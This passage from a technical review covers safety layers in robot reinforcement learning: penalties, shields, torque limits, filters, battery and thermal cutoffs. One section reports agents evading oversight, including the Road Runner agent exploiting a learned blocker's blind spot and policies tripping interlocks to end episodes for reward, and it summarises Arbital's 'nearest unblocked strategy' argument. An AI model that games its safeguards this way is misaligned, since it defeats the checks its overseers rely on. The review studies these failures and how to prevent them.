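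A larger penalty tightens the limit. In the proof, it adds little to the possible loss of reward, which is proportional to penalty + 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.99, raising the penalty from 1 to 10 increases this sum only from 101 to 110. That seems to conflict with the experience of Thumm and colleagues, for whom a tenfold increase ruined performance, but their set-up was different. The proof also treats ε as fixed, whereas in practice a larger penalty can make it harder for the algorithm to find a good policy, which increases ε.

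The proof requires that every state where the layer might intervene also offers an action that avoids the intervention. Otherwise, a policy might accept the penalty because the rewards it collects before the intervention outweigh it. In one experiment, a simulated two-legged runner called the half-cheetah had to keep part of its body within a certain height range. A simple layer that predicted the height after a single action prevented every violation during training, but the policies were consistently unsafe without it. Wagener and colleagues think this was probably because in some states every action triggered the layer. Policies trained with a layer that planned several steps ahead stayed safe after it was removed.

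Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Guardrails*, compared three ways of using a barrier function as an instructor. A wheeled robot had to reach a goal in a 1.5 m square arena with one obstacle. Collisions cost reward but did not end the episode. All three versions used SAC:

- With a filter that overrode actions near the obstacle, the policy learned to reach the goal. Without the filter, it drove straight through the obstacle. Its critic had assigned high values to positions inside it.
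- With a penalty for differing from the barrier function's action, but no override, the policy learned neither to reach the goal nor to avoid the obstacle.
- With a blend of the two actions, in which the barrier function's share gradually fell to zero, the policy learned both. By the end of training it rarely came close enough to the obstacle to activate the barrier function.

In the third version, the policy first learned to reach the goal and then, as the protection faded, to avoid the obstacle. It also learned to drive back out after a collision. Guerrier and colleagues ran one policy of each type on a real four-wheeled robot, and the robot's paths closely matched those in simulation. The result agrees with Carr and colleagues' earlier experiment with a fading shield. The method also has the same drawback, because the policy learns about collisions partly by having them.

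Guerrier and colleagues conclude that reward signals alone may not be enough to teach avoidance. Their comparison did not include combining a filter with a penalty, which worked for Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues.

### Fewer interventions without worse performance

If the layer will stay on, the best-supported choice is to train with it and add a proportional penalty, trying several weights. On Markgraf and colleagues' drone, this reduced interventions and raised rewards for both algorithms. In tasks where the best route runs along the edge of the safe set, their distance term and Thumm and colleagues' proactive projection have done better. If the policy must work alone and some failures during training are acceptable, the layer can be faded out, which has worked in small tasks.

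The experiments give conflicting results on whether good performance requires a penalty. Oh and colleagues trained policies without one and saw no loss in final reward, but on Markgraf and colleagues' pendulum, A2C scored −177 without a penalty and −25 with the best penalty weight. Oh and colleagues' theorem applies only to algorithms that are guaranteed to converge, and action aliasing can keep a practical algorithm from finding the best policy. Oh and colleagues also used a different algorithm, SAC, and different tasks.

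Markgraf and colleagues' explanation, that penalties help only when acting safely also improves performance, doesn't fit every result either. Part of the figure of eight lay outside the drone's permitted space, yet the penalised policies flew it well. The penalty weights from these experiments are also a poor guide for a new robot, because the right weight depends on the size of the task reward and the units of the actions.

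## Do learned policies find gaps in the layer, or trigger it on purpose?

Penalizing a policy whenever the safety layer intervenes rewards any way of avoiding interventions, including doing the forbidden thing where the layer fails to respond. Learned policies have found such gaps in simulation. They can also learn to end episodes early when that increases their total reward, so a policy could in principle learn to trip an interlock. There appears to be no published case of a policy doing so on a real machine.

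### The Road Runner experiment

The clearest case of a policy finding a gap comes from *Trial without Error* (2017), in which Saunders, Sastry and colleagues trained agents on three Atari games. For the first four and a half hours, a person watched every frame. When an agent chose an action that would cause a "catastrophe", the person replaced it with a safe one and the agent lost reward. The team then trained a neural network, the "blocker", to imitate the person's decisions. The blocker took over for the next 12 to 24 hours, with the game running at full speed.

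In Road Runner, the player controls a bird that has to escape from a coyote, and the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. The bird can easily avoid this by running continuously, but an agent that hasn't mastered the second level can score more points by dying at the right moment, because the game then repeats part of the first level.

At first the blocker kept deaths rare, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. Videos showed that the blocker still prevented the usual way of dying for points, but the agent had learned to move along the top edge of the screen to the top right corner and wait there until the coyote killed it. Saunders and colleagues suspect that the blocker failed because this position looks so different from others in the game. The agent was penalized only for blocked actions, so a death that the blocker missed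 earned the extra points without a penalty.

The agent didn't need to know anything about the blocker to do this. Random exploration produced some deaths that the blocker missed, and training reinforced the ones that led to more points. The blocker had also failed a few times earlier, but those deaths coincided with lower scores, and the death rate soon fell again.

The team spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the blocker's 20,000 training frames, then retrained it. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight. Wrong labels therefore seem to explain much of the gap, though the agent still died about once every 10,000 frames.

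This blocker was learned, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a hardwired layer such as a thermal cutoff, which only compares one temperature with one threshold. A neural network that classifies images can fail on any image unlike those it was trained on, and nobody can list all such images in advance.

But a learned blocker isn't always easy to get around. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, and the blocker stopped every attempt, even by an agent that the team had previously rewarded for going there. The harm in Pong had one simple form, while the bird in Road Runner can die in many places that look different.

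The Pong results also showed that a policy may keep attempting blocked actions for as long as it keeps learning. After mastering the game, the agent still attempted a catastrophe about once every 100 episodes. The attempts stopped completely only when the team froze the network and removed the randomness from its choices. Saunders and colleagues attribute the attempts to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned about a mistake after it stops experiencing that mistake.

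### An exact rule in Catcher

Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, tested a fixed rule in Catcher, a simplified version of Pong. They gave the paddle a speed limit, with a large reward penalty for exceeding it. A short program blocked any action that would break the limit.

Over 16 trials, the protected agent never broke the limit, and the blocking didn't seem to disturb its learning. An unprotected agent also learned to avoid high speeds. After 400,000 actions it scored nearly as well as the protected one, but its total reward over training was about five times worse.

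The program had no gap because it tested exactly what its designers had defined as harmful. However, the agent in Catcher also had no incentive to look for one, since speeding only reduced its reward, whereas dying in Road Runner earned points. Catcher therefore provides little evidence about how well an exact rule would work against a policy that could earn more reward by getting around it.

A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, which makes it easy to test, but also means that a gap works every time. Suppose an unsafe shortcut earns 1 point if the layer misses it and costs 10 if the layer intervenes. If the layer misses a fraction p of attempts at random, an attempt earns on average

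p × 1 − (1 − p) × 10

This is positive only if p is above about 91%, so the policy still learns to avoid the shortcut if the layer misses one attempt in ten. Where the layer always misses, the shortcut increases the policy's reward every time. If there is no penalty and an override doesn't otherwise reduce the reward, any chance of a miss makes the attempt worthwhile.

Experiments with a simulated lunar lander in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* also suggest that randomly missed emergency stops do limited damage. One training method penalized stops while keeping the policy close to an earlier, partly competent one. Policies trained this way still landed successfully 95% of the time when 99% of the stops due at each step were missed, compared with 99% of the time when none were.

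### Where a fixed rule has gaps

A rule can be programmed correctly and still rest on a wrong model, as the wall robot's filter did on the slippery floor. Abel and colleagues showed that if the designer's estimate of each action's value is off by at most β, a rule can block every action that is more than 4β worse than the best one, without ever blocking the best one. Mistakes of up to 4β may still get through, and they can add up. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that made a mistake of size 4β at every step would lose 400β in total.

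*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that estimates its model from data and keeps updating it during training. But some of that data has to come from actions the shield currently blocks, so improving the shield requires taking some of the risks it is meant to prevent.

Another kind of gap involves a quantity that the rule doesn't measure. In one of the lunar lander experiments, the emergency stop responded only to horizontal motion. Some policies trained with it crashed into the ground, which the rule could not detect. Another rule stopped the lander if it descended too fast near the ground. Policies trained only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground, so they satisfied the rule but never landed.

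Harm can also build up through actions that are each permitted. A filter that allows any push below 20 newtons won't stop a robot from moving a vase off a table with ten gentle pushes. To catch this, a layer has to keep a running total. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) models an observer who adds up the cost of the agent's actions and becomes more likely to stop it as the total grows. A thermal cutoff works similarly, because a motor's temperature reflects its recent work.

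A sensor error can defeat a rule that is otherwise correct. At 2 m/s, the wall robot needs 1 m to stop. If its distance sensor reads 30 cm too far and the filter brakes at the last moment, braking starts 70 cm from the wall and the robot hits it at about 1.1 m/s. A policy can't exploit an error that occurs at random, but a laser scanner that can't detect glass doors misses the same door every day. If that door is on the shortest route, training could favor driving into it as long as the penalty for crashing is too small.

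Finally, a layer can respond on time and still fail because its response doesn't work. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out that a humanoid can't simply cut its power in an emergency, because it would fall. It needs a fallback controller to keep it balanced until it reaches a safe pose, and from some states that controller fails. According to *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026), humanoids typically carry out a fixed stopping maneuver without checking whether it can succeed. The paper proposes using two learned estimates of whether the robot can still stop. If either is unfavorable, the robot goes into a damping mode instead of attempting the stop. Training without emergency stops gives a policy no incentive to stay in states from which one would work.

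### The nearest unblocked strategy

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a website about AI alignment and mathematics, makes a general argument that closing one gap will often lead a learner to another. If an AI prefers some behavior X, and its designers add a penalty that they think covers everything like X, the AI may next choose the behavior most similar to X that the penalty doesn't cover.

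The article imagines an AI whose goal is human happiness. It plans to give people heroin, so the programmers penalize that. It then switches to cocaine, and later to inventing a new drug that they haven't banned. When the programmers forbid it to administer any drugs, it plans to build a machine to administer them, then to pay people to do it. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives a reason to expect this pattern, which is that the forbidden behavior probably scored highly on the AI's original goal, and a ban doesn't change that goal.

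Arbital gives three conditions for the problem to recur:

- The system searches for whatever achieves its goal, so blocking one solution leads it to others.
- The domain is too complicated for anyone to describe every similar solution.
- The designers can't state exactly what they value in that domain.

Road Runner met all three. The agent was searching for points, the screen could show a great many situations, and the score didn't capture what the researchers wanted. When one way of raising the score by dying was blocked, the agent found another. The article gives noughts and crosses as a counterexample. If a program may not play in the center, no other square works almost like it, because there are only nine squares to check.

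Many hardwired layers can block every route to the failure they guard against. A motor can overheat in many ways, but they all raise the same temperature, so a working cutoff at the right spot covers them all. Arbital recommends listing permitted behaviors instead of forbidden ones, much as a shield does with its safe set. A shield protects only the quantities in its model, so it wouldn't protect a vase that the model leaves out.

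A commenter on the article, addressed as Paul, objects that the problem mainly counts against systems that maximize an explicit goal with ad hoc penalties attached. Paul thinks this design looks hopeless for many reasons, so sensible people won't build advanced AI that way. The reply is that other designs will probably also end up searching for a maximum over a large range of options. The objection is weaker for today's robots, which normally use a fixed reward with a safety layer underneath.

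Arbital's argument also has little experimental support. Its evidence is that people often find legal ways around new laws, and the article concedes that people are a poor analogy for algorithms. In the game Road Runner, a single round of corrections cut deaths by a factor of 20. This is better than the argument would suggest, although the game is far simpler than the settings the argument is about.

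### When ending the episode pays

A policy might also trigger a layer deliberately because of what happens next. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of tests for learning algorithms, includes a very small example. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. It should keep moving if every step earns +1 and leave immediately if every step earns −1.

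Suppose a robot has 200 steps to reach a goal worth 50 points. A good policy reaches it in 100 steps, which ends the episode. The robot can also end the episode by tripping an interlock after 10 steps. The table shows the total undiscounted reward for three choices of the reward per step.

| Reward per step | Reach the goal | Trip the interlock | Use all 200 steps without success |
|---|---|---|---|
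| −1 | −50 | −10 | −200 |
| −0.1 | 40 | −1 | −20 |
| +1 | 150 | 10 | 200 |

With a reward of −1 per step, tripping the interlock is the best available policy. A penalty of more than 40 points for tripping it would make reaching the goal better. But early in training, before the policy has found the goal, the alternative to tripping is to use all 200 steps and lose 200 points, so the penalty has to exceed 190 to make tripping the worse option. With a penalty of 100, the policy could learn to trip the interlock every time and never find the goal.

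At −0.1 per step, reaching the goal is clearly best, but a policy that hasn't found the goal still does better by tripping the interlock. A positive reward per step removes that incentive but can create an incentive to stall. At +1, the robot gets the most reward by wandering until time runs out.

Hamilton and colleagues guarded against early endings in their pendulum task. An episode ended if the pendulum broke its angle limit, and they added 5 to the reward at every step:

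reward = 5 − (θ² + 0.1ω² + 0.001u²)

Here θ is the angle, ω the angular speed and u the control input. The 5 makes most rewards positive, so falling early lowers the total reward. Without it, a clumsy policy that loses 0.3 per step would lose 60 over a full 200-step episode, while one that falls after 10 steps, losing 1 per step, would lose only 10. With the 5 included, the totals are +940 and +40.

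This was a precaution, not a response to a policy that had fallen on purpose. The angle limit ended episodes, not the safety layer. The shift should have made no difference to learning for the PPO policies, because their discount factor was zero.

*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows the effect on a similar pendulum by mapping how the total cost changes with the planned movement. When each step could only add cost, ending episodes early created a false optimum, where the best small change was to head for termination and avoid further costs. Adding a bonus for every step the episode continued removed the false optimum.

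Another remedy changes how the algorithm records a stop. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* recommends treating it as a truncation, meaning that data collection ends but the algorithm still counts the estimated value of what would have followed. With e equal to 1 for a stop and 0 otherwise, the target for the critic changes from −e to

−e + γV(s′)

where V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state. In the robot example, a policy that tripped the interlock would then still pay for the steps it skipped. The same change also prevents the opposite problem, in which a policy avoids stops at the expense of its task.

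### Cases in simulators and on robots

The Road Runner agent is the clearest documented case of a policy ending its own life in a game for reward. Two simulator studies from 2025 describe a weaker case, in which the reward gives the policy no incentive to survive. *CrafterDojo* trained a policy to collect achievements in a survival game. Without a penalty for dying, its episodes ended early once there was nothing more it could unlock. Adding the penalty made it survive longer, which also gave it time for slower achievements such as finding diamonds.

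*CaRL* (2025) reports a similar problem in a driving simulator. The car earned reward for progress along its route, but it could finish the route before the scene ended. After that, crashing carried no penalty, so the designers added a survival bonus.

Among work on real robots, the closest description of deliberate triggering is in *Reactive Stepping for Humanoid Robots using Reinforcement Learning* (Duburcq, Schramm and colleagues, 2022). They trained a policy to recover from pushes on Atalante, a medical exoskeleton that carries people with disabilities. Training episodes ended when, for example, the pelvis dropped too low or the feet came too close together. They warn that unless the reward always stays positive, the agent "tends to kill itself on purpose". The warning is about training in simulation, not the behavior of the real exoskeleton.

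Designers of walking robots now routinely guard against this. *SoloParkour* (2024) adds 0.5 to the reward at every step and raises any negative total to zero. *HuMBLE* (2026) includes a constant survival reward to discourage early endings. These precautions may be one reason published examples are rare.

When rewards are positive, ending an episode is a useful way to deter violations. *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) trained a four-legged robot by cutting its future rewards whenever it broke a limit, with larger cuts for larger violations. In simulation, its joints exceeded their torque limits 0.5% of the time, compared with 8% for another constrained method. With more than 60 limits, policies trained by cutting off all future rewards at any violation earned no reward.

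Most policies also train in simulators without a physical interlock, so they can't learn to trip one. That is starting to change. In *ENPIRE* (2026), real robots practice tasks such as inserting pins, and breaking a safety limit counts as a failure and triggers an automatic reset. If the reward depends only on success, breaking the limit earns nothing. But if designers rewarded successes per hour, breaking the limit might be the fastest way to restart a hopeless attempt.

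## What do policies do at torque limits and behind smoothing filters?

Learned policies often drive motors to the torque limit, because maximum torque tends to earn the most reward and reaching the limit usually carries no penalty. A smoothing filter makes these commands change more gradually, but the reward still favors them. Problems arise on real robots when their limits are tighter than the simulator's.

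### How a target angle becomes torque

With the motor's limit included, the spring-and-damper rule that turns a policy's target angle into torque is

torque = clip(Kp × (target angle − actual angle) − Kd × joint speed, −limit, +limit)

where "clip" returns the nearest value within the limits. Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, provide realistic numbers for Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. They used a stiffness Kp of 60 N·m per radian and a damping Kd of 1.5 N·m per rad/s. By their estimate, the knee can produce at most 97 N·m in one direction at speeds up to about 9.5 rad/s. Above that the limit falls, reaching zero at about 25 rad/s.

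The table assumes it falls linearly, as in the motor model of *ToddlerBot* (2025), an open-source humanoid, and leaves out a further limit that depends on the knee's angle.

| Target ahead of joint (rad) | Joint speed (rad/s) | Requested torque (N·m) | Cap (N·m) | Delivered (N·m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 30 | 97 | 30 |
| 2 | 0 | 120 | 97 | 97 |
| 3 | 0 | 180 | 97 | 97 |
| 2 | 15 | 97.5 | 63 | 63 |

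To get the full 97 N·m from a knee at rest, the policy has to set a target 1.6 radians (93°) beyond the current angle. The knee may be unable to bend that far, but it doesn't need to, because the target only serves to produce torque.

A softer spring requires targets even farther from the joint's current position. Inami and colleagues used a stiffness of about 15 N·m per radian at the G1's knees. At that stiffness, producing the standard G1's maximum knee torque of 90 N·m would require a target 6 radians away, almost a full turn. They let the policy add torque directly at the knees and hips because they expected this to drive the joints more efficiently.

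Designers can prevent extreme targets by bounding the policy's output. In *ImpedanceMimic* (2026), each output lies between −1 and 1, so the torque available at the reference pose is at most the output scale times the stiffness. The bound has to be wide enough for the task. Spot's output scale is 0.2, so outputs between −1 and 1 would allow only 12 N·m of torque at its default pose.

A torque limit also causes action aliasing, as in the second and third rows of the table, where different requests produce the same 97 N·m. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that torque clipping hurt learning because it distorted the relation between the policy's actions and the robot's motion. The torque limits were therefore enforced only on the real robot, not in the simulator. A cap on the position error already bounded the force that the controller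 could request.

A damping setting, rather than the policy, can cause saturation, meaning torque that stays at its limit. *ImpedanceMimic* describes how a setting that is stable while a limb touches something can become unstable when the limb moves freely. The controller then amplifies its own errors, and the torque flips between the positive and negative limits.

### Why optimization pushes commands to the extremes

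Switching a motor between its two extremes is known as bang-bang control. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, explain why learned policies tend towards it, using a result from optimal control theory. Suppose a motor command a can take any value from −1 to 1 and affects the machine's motion linearly. At each instant, the best command is the one that maximizes

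k × a − cost of a

where k is the future benefit of pushing in the positive direction. If effort is free, this is a straight line, and the highest point of a straight line is always at one end. Only the sign of k matters, so a slightly useful push gets the same full effort as a vital one. The next table gives the best command for three values of k.

| k | Effort is free | Cost equals size of a | Cost equals a² |
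|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the squared cost leads to intermediate commands, and a large enough benefit still pushes the command to its limit.

In experiments with four learning algorithms on standard simulated tasks, Seyde and colleagues replaced the usual policy, which can choose any value, with one that could choose only the two extremes. It generally did just as well. After training, the ordinary policies also tended to choose the extremes, although in one task they used full force to swing a pole up and almost none to balance it.

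Penalizing effort made the commands gentler but could also stop the policy from exploring. In tasks with rare rewards, ordinary policies trained with a penalty learned to save effort and never solved the task.

Bang-bang control also appears on real machines. In *Heavy Metal Acrobatics*, Lorentz, Egli and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to swing a 5-tonne loader from four wheels onto its front two. The policy commanded full speed backward, then forward, then backward again. This worked in all 23 trials at the two lower arm positions, and in 11 of 14 with the arm higher than in training. Full effort seems reasonable here, since the maneuver takes the machine's drive to its limits.

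It is less suitable for a robot that has to keep running. In simulation, Inami and colleagues found that torque saturated at the G1's hip-pitch joints, which swing the legs forward and back. They then added recordings of seven 50 m sprints by two human runners to the training, using a method called an adversarial motion prior. A second network learns to distinguish the robot's movements from the human ones, and the policy earns reward for movements the network can't distinguish. This reduced the saturation, though the paper doesn't report by how much. Gaits that relied on full hip torque probably looked unlike human running and so earned less reward.

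The team also penalized squared hip torque to limit heating, which corresponds to the last column of the table. They added similar penalties at other leg joints so that the policy wouldn't shift the load there.

### What a smoothing filter does

The simplest low-pass filter mixes each new command with the previous output:

filtered command = β × previous filtered command + (1 − β) × new command

For a policy that runs 50 times a second, a smoothing filter with β = 0.6 removes most changes faster than about 4 cycles a second. If the command jumps from 0 to 1, the output goes to 0.40, 0.64, 0.78 and 0.87 over the next four decisions. The output lags a steadily moving command by β/(1 − β) = 1.5 decisions, or 30 milliseconds. A command that flips between +1 and −1 at every decision comes out as ±0.25.

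This kind of filter delays saturation but doesn't prevent it. Suppose Spot's knee is at rest and the policy moves the target 2 radians ahead. If the knee barely moves at first, the torque rises to 48, 77 and 94 N·m over the first three decisions and reaches the 97 N·m cap at the fourth. But if the policy moves the target 5 radians ahead, the filter passes 2 radians immediately, which is enough for full torque. A policy trained behind a filter could therefore learn to cancel the filter's effect by exaggerating its commands, unless something bounds its outputs.

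Designers often combine filters with rewards for smoothness. *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (2024) used both, with the filter's cutoff at 4 Hz. A jumping policy trained without the filter still jumped, but it jittered and earned less reward. Increasing the smoothness reward could have compensated, but too large a reward might have taught the robot to stand still.

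Filters can also reduce falls during training. In *Gait in Eight* (2025), a study of training four-legged robots on real hardware, training without a filter gave the highest reward, while a low-pass filter led to the fewest falls. A One-Euro filter, which smooths less when the signal changes quickly, came in between on both measures.

### Adding or removing a filter after training

A policy needs to train with the filter it will run with, because the filter's lag changes how the robot responds. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) studied this with a simple task in which an agent sees its distance from a goal and chooses how far to move. The ideal action equals that distance and reaches the goal in one step. With the β = 0.6 filter added, an agent that follows the same rule from 1 m away overshoots the goal, moving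 to 0.40 m, 0.88 m, 1.22 m and 1.33 m from its start before turning back.

Mysore and colleagues ran this test with a trained neural network and several filters they had tuned for a conventional controller. A median filter and a filter like the one above caused slight overshoot and oscillation. A finite impulse response filter, which takes a weighted average of a fixed number of recent commands, caused a complete loss of control.

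Training behind a filter can fail too. The filter's memory affects what the robot does next, so if the policy can't observe that memory, the same observation and action can lead to different results. In preliminary tests by Mysore and colleagues, policies that couldn't observe it sometimes failed to learn at all. Adding it to their observations helped in simple tasks but not on the drone. Later work, including the 2024 bipedal study, has had more success.

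There seems to be no comparable published test that removes a filter after a policy has trained with it. Removing the filter could be dangerous. In the knee example, a policy that had learned to request 5 radians to get 2 would then send the full 5 to the joint controller.

### Making the policy itself smooth

Mysore and colleagues proposed training the network to produce smooth commands instead. Their method, CAPS, subtracts two penalties from the training objective:

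λT × ‖π(s) − π(s′)‖ + λS × ‖π(s) − π(s̄)‖

Here π(s) is the action in state s, s′ is the next state, s̄ is a randomly chosen state close to s, and the two λ weights set the strength of the penalties. The first term discourages sudden changes in the action over time, and the second discourages different actions in nearly identical states. On a real drone, a controller trained with CAPS drew an average of 4.9 amps, compared with 22.9 for an earlier learned controller, but its average tracking error was 9.3 degrees per second, up from 5.2.

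Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, used a single penalty on how sharply the policy responds to its observations:

λ × average of ‖∇s log π(a | s)‖²

The gradient measures how much a small change in the observation s changes the probability of action a. In the simulated results comparing the approaches, lower jitter and energy are better.

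| Training | Action jitter | Energy | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 42.2 | 42.7 | 28.9 |
| Low-pass filter | 7.9 | 32.8 | 25.0 |
| Smoothness rewards | 5.7 | 25.9 | 26.6 |
| Lipschitz penalty | 3.2 | 24.6 | 26.0 |

The unsmoothed policies earned the most reward, but Chen and colleagues consider them too jittery for real robots. The filter was the least effective of the three remedies, and they suggest it hindered exploration.

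More recent comparisons are less favorable to the Lipschitz penalty. In *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026) found that a simulated G1's leg commands changed faster with the penalty (8.8 rad/s) than with ordinary smoothness rewards (5.9 rad/s). Their method sets separate limits for the upper and lower body on quantities such as joint acceleration and torque. It reduces the policy's expected future reward as the policy approaches a limit, much as *CaT* does after a violation. Upper-body commands changed at 0.65 rad/s with this method, compared with 1.7 rad/s with smoothness rewards.

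Too much smoothing can also stop a policy from learning a skill. In *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026), a strong penalty on changes in action prevented a simulated character from learning a backflip.

None of these penalties replaces a fixed filter where an abrupt command could break the machine, because a filter acts on every command, while a penalty only affects what the policy tends to do in the states it trained on. Chen and colleagues, for example, penalize the average sharpness over those states because computing the maximum over all states is impractical. *LipsNet++* builds a filter into the network to remove noise from the observations, but training adjusts that filter along with the rest of the policy, so it isn't a hardwired layer.

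### Battery voltage

A joint can stay within its own torque limit and still contribute to a shutdown, because all the joints draw on the same battery. *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids* (Ongan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a humanoid that jumps up to monkey bars, swings along them and jumps down. In early attempts, the jump drew so much current that the robot browned out (the voltage fell too low to keep it running).

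They added the battery to the simulator. In their model, the voltage moves towards

51 V − 0.0375 × sum of all joint torques (in N·m)

with a time constant of 0.1 s and a floor of 30 V. Torques adding up to 400 N·m would eventually pull the voltage down to 36 V. The simulator then reduces each motor's maximum torque and top speed in proportion, to 71% of normal. A burst of the same torque lasting only 0.05 s would lower the voltage to about 45 V.

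Ongan and colleagues also penalized the policy whenever the voltage fell below 40 V. The robot never browned out in the hardware trials and completed the whole sequence in 14 of the 15. In one recorded run the voltage dipped to 34.7 V during the jump, so the policy had learned to avoid the shutdown but not all of the penalized range.

The same robot has a fixed layer that clips target angles to a safe range. Ongan and colleagues added an intervention penalty that grows with the amount clipped, to keep the policy from relying on the clipping.

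### When the simulated limit is too loose

If a simulator lets Spot's knee produce 97 N·m at any speed, a policy can learn a gait that uses all of it at 15 rad/s. The real knee delivers 63 N·m at that speed, about a third less than the gait requires. Shin, Cha and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem in *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion*. When simulated motors respond instantly, policies learn to rely on abrupt changes in torque that real motors can't produce. *Multi-expert learning of adaptive legged locomotion* (2020) used low-pass filters in training to imitate the slower response of real motors.

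Miller and colleagues trained running policies for the Spot robot in simulation. Their first policies reached 3.7 m/s on a running track, and the real motors produced less torque than expected. They recorded the robot following a set of commands, then adjusted the simulated joint friction and the knee's torque and speed limits until simulated runs resembled the recordings. A policy retrained with the new values reached 5.2 m/s, compared with 1.6 m/s for Spot's standard controller. The torque limits may account for only part of the gain, because they also changed friction and slightly adjusted the rewards.

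The improved simulator still lacked the limits on how much power the robot can distribute to its motors. Both the old and retrained policies had trouble swinging the legs forward fast enough. As a knee fell further behind its target angle, the joint controller requested even more torque, which the motor couldn't deliver. The retrained policy coped better, with steadier commands.

Designers can also prepare a policy for limits they don't know exactly. Ongan and colleagues randomly reduced the motors' torque and speed limits by up to 20% during training and varied the battery's voltage drop between 0.5 and 1.5 times the estimate. Miller and colleagues kept the torque limits fixed at their fitted values. Random variation protects against errors in the estimates, but it may make the robot slower, since the policy also has to work with motors weaker than the real ones.

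## Do walking robots learn to avoid thermal cutoffs?

Walking robots don't learn to avoid thermal cutoffs through ordinary training, because most simulations don't model motor temperature and an episode ends long before a real leg motor would get hot. Several teams have changed the reward to discourage heat or uneven loads, and trained policies that stay below the cutoff.

### How a robot overheats

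The current that produces a motor's torque also heats its copper windings, and the heat grows with the square of the torque. For the hip and thigh motors of the four-legged Unitree Go2, Ségas and colleagues measured

heat in watts = 0.494 × (torque in N·m)²

At 10 N·m a motor produces 49 W of heat, and at 20 N·m it produces 198 W. Two motors that share a 20 N·m load equally produce 99 W between them, half as much as one motor carrying it alone. These figures are for 25 °C. At 85 °C the copper has a higher resistance, so the same torque produces 24% more heat.

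The Go2 shuts down when any one of its twelve leg motors reaches about 86 °C. The motor that overheats is often one that cools poorly. The hip motors sit deep inside the body and lose heat to the air less than half as easily as the thigh and knee motors.

Under a steady gait, each motor approaches a final temperature at which it loses heat as fast as it produces it. Ignoring heat from neighboring motors,

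temperature = final − (final − start) × e^(−t/τ)

where t is the time since the start and τ is the time constant, which sets how quickly the motor warms up. Suppose τ is 14 minutes and the motor starts at 25 °C. If its final temperature is 131 °C, it reaches the cutoff after 12 minutes. If its final temperature is 90 °C, it takes 39 minutes, and at 85 °C it never gets there. A change of gait worth five degrees can therefore decide whether the robot stops at all.

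### Why ordinary training ignores heat

In the studies below, training episodes last between a few seconds and 40 seconds. Ségas and colleagues calculated that 10 W of extra heat raises a Go2 motor's temperature by about half a degree over 20 seconds, but eventually by about 20 degrees.

Both numbers follow from the motor's thermal properties. It takes 421 joules to warm the motor by one degree, and 10 W for 20 seconds supplies only 200. The motor sheds roughly 0.5 W more for each degree it warms up, so it has to get 20 degrees hotter to shed another 10 W. (Dividing 421 by 0.5 gives the time constant of 14 minutes.)

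A policy that will overheat after 20 minutes therefore gets almost the same reward in training as one that never will, even if the simulator tracks temperature and the reward penalizes it. Longer episodes alone wouldn't solve this, because the discount factor gives almost no weight to a shutdown many minutes away.

Ségas and colleagues trained an ordinary policy for comparison. Their thermal model predicted that if the robot carried 5 kg on its back in 30 °C air, its hottest motor would heat toward 131 °C. Without a load, the predicted temperature was 91 °C, still above the cutoff. This policy's reward already penalized high power and uneven power across the joints, but those general-purpose penalties weren't enough to keep the predicted temperature below the cutoff.

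### A temperature reward for Olaf's neck

Disney's snowman robot has a heavy head on a slim neck with small motors, and a costume that makes overheating more likely. Müller and colleagues gave the policy the motor temperatures as an input and added a simple thermal model to the simulator:

rate of heating = −0.038 × (T − 43.9) + 0.377 × torque²

Here T is the motor's temperature in °C, and 43.9 is the fitted temperature of its surroundings. They then borrowed the condition from control barrier functions, with a limit of 80 °C:

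rate of heating ≤ 0.312 × (80 − T)

A motor at 70 °C is allowed to warm by at most 3.1 °C per second, and a motor at 80 °C is not allowed to warm at all. At 85 °C it must cool by at least 1.6 °C per second, the rate at which it cools when it produces no torque. Müller and colleagues chose the factor of 0.312 so that a motor at that temperature could still meet the condition. Unlike a safety filter, the condition never changes an action and only lowers the training reward by the amount of any violation.

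They tested the policy on a motion in which Olaf looks up and slowly turns his head from side to side. Without the temperature reward, the motor that tilts the neck reached 100 °C within 40 seconds, and they stopped the test to protect the motor. With the reward, the robot repeated the motion for an hour, and the motor averaged 77.3 °C over the last minute. As the motor approached 80 °C, the policy moved the head towards a more level position. This took extra torque at first but reduced the torque needed afterwards.

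The neck is an easier case than a leg. If the model's coefficients are rates per second, as the rapid heating suggests, its time constant is about 26 seconds, so a short episode can cover most of a warm-up. The head can also drop a little without making the robot fall.

### Applying the reward to legs

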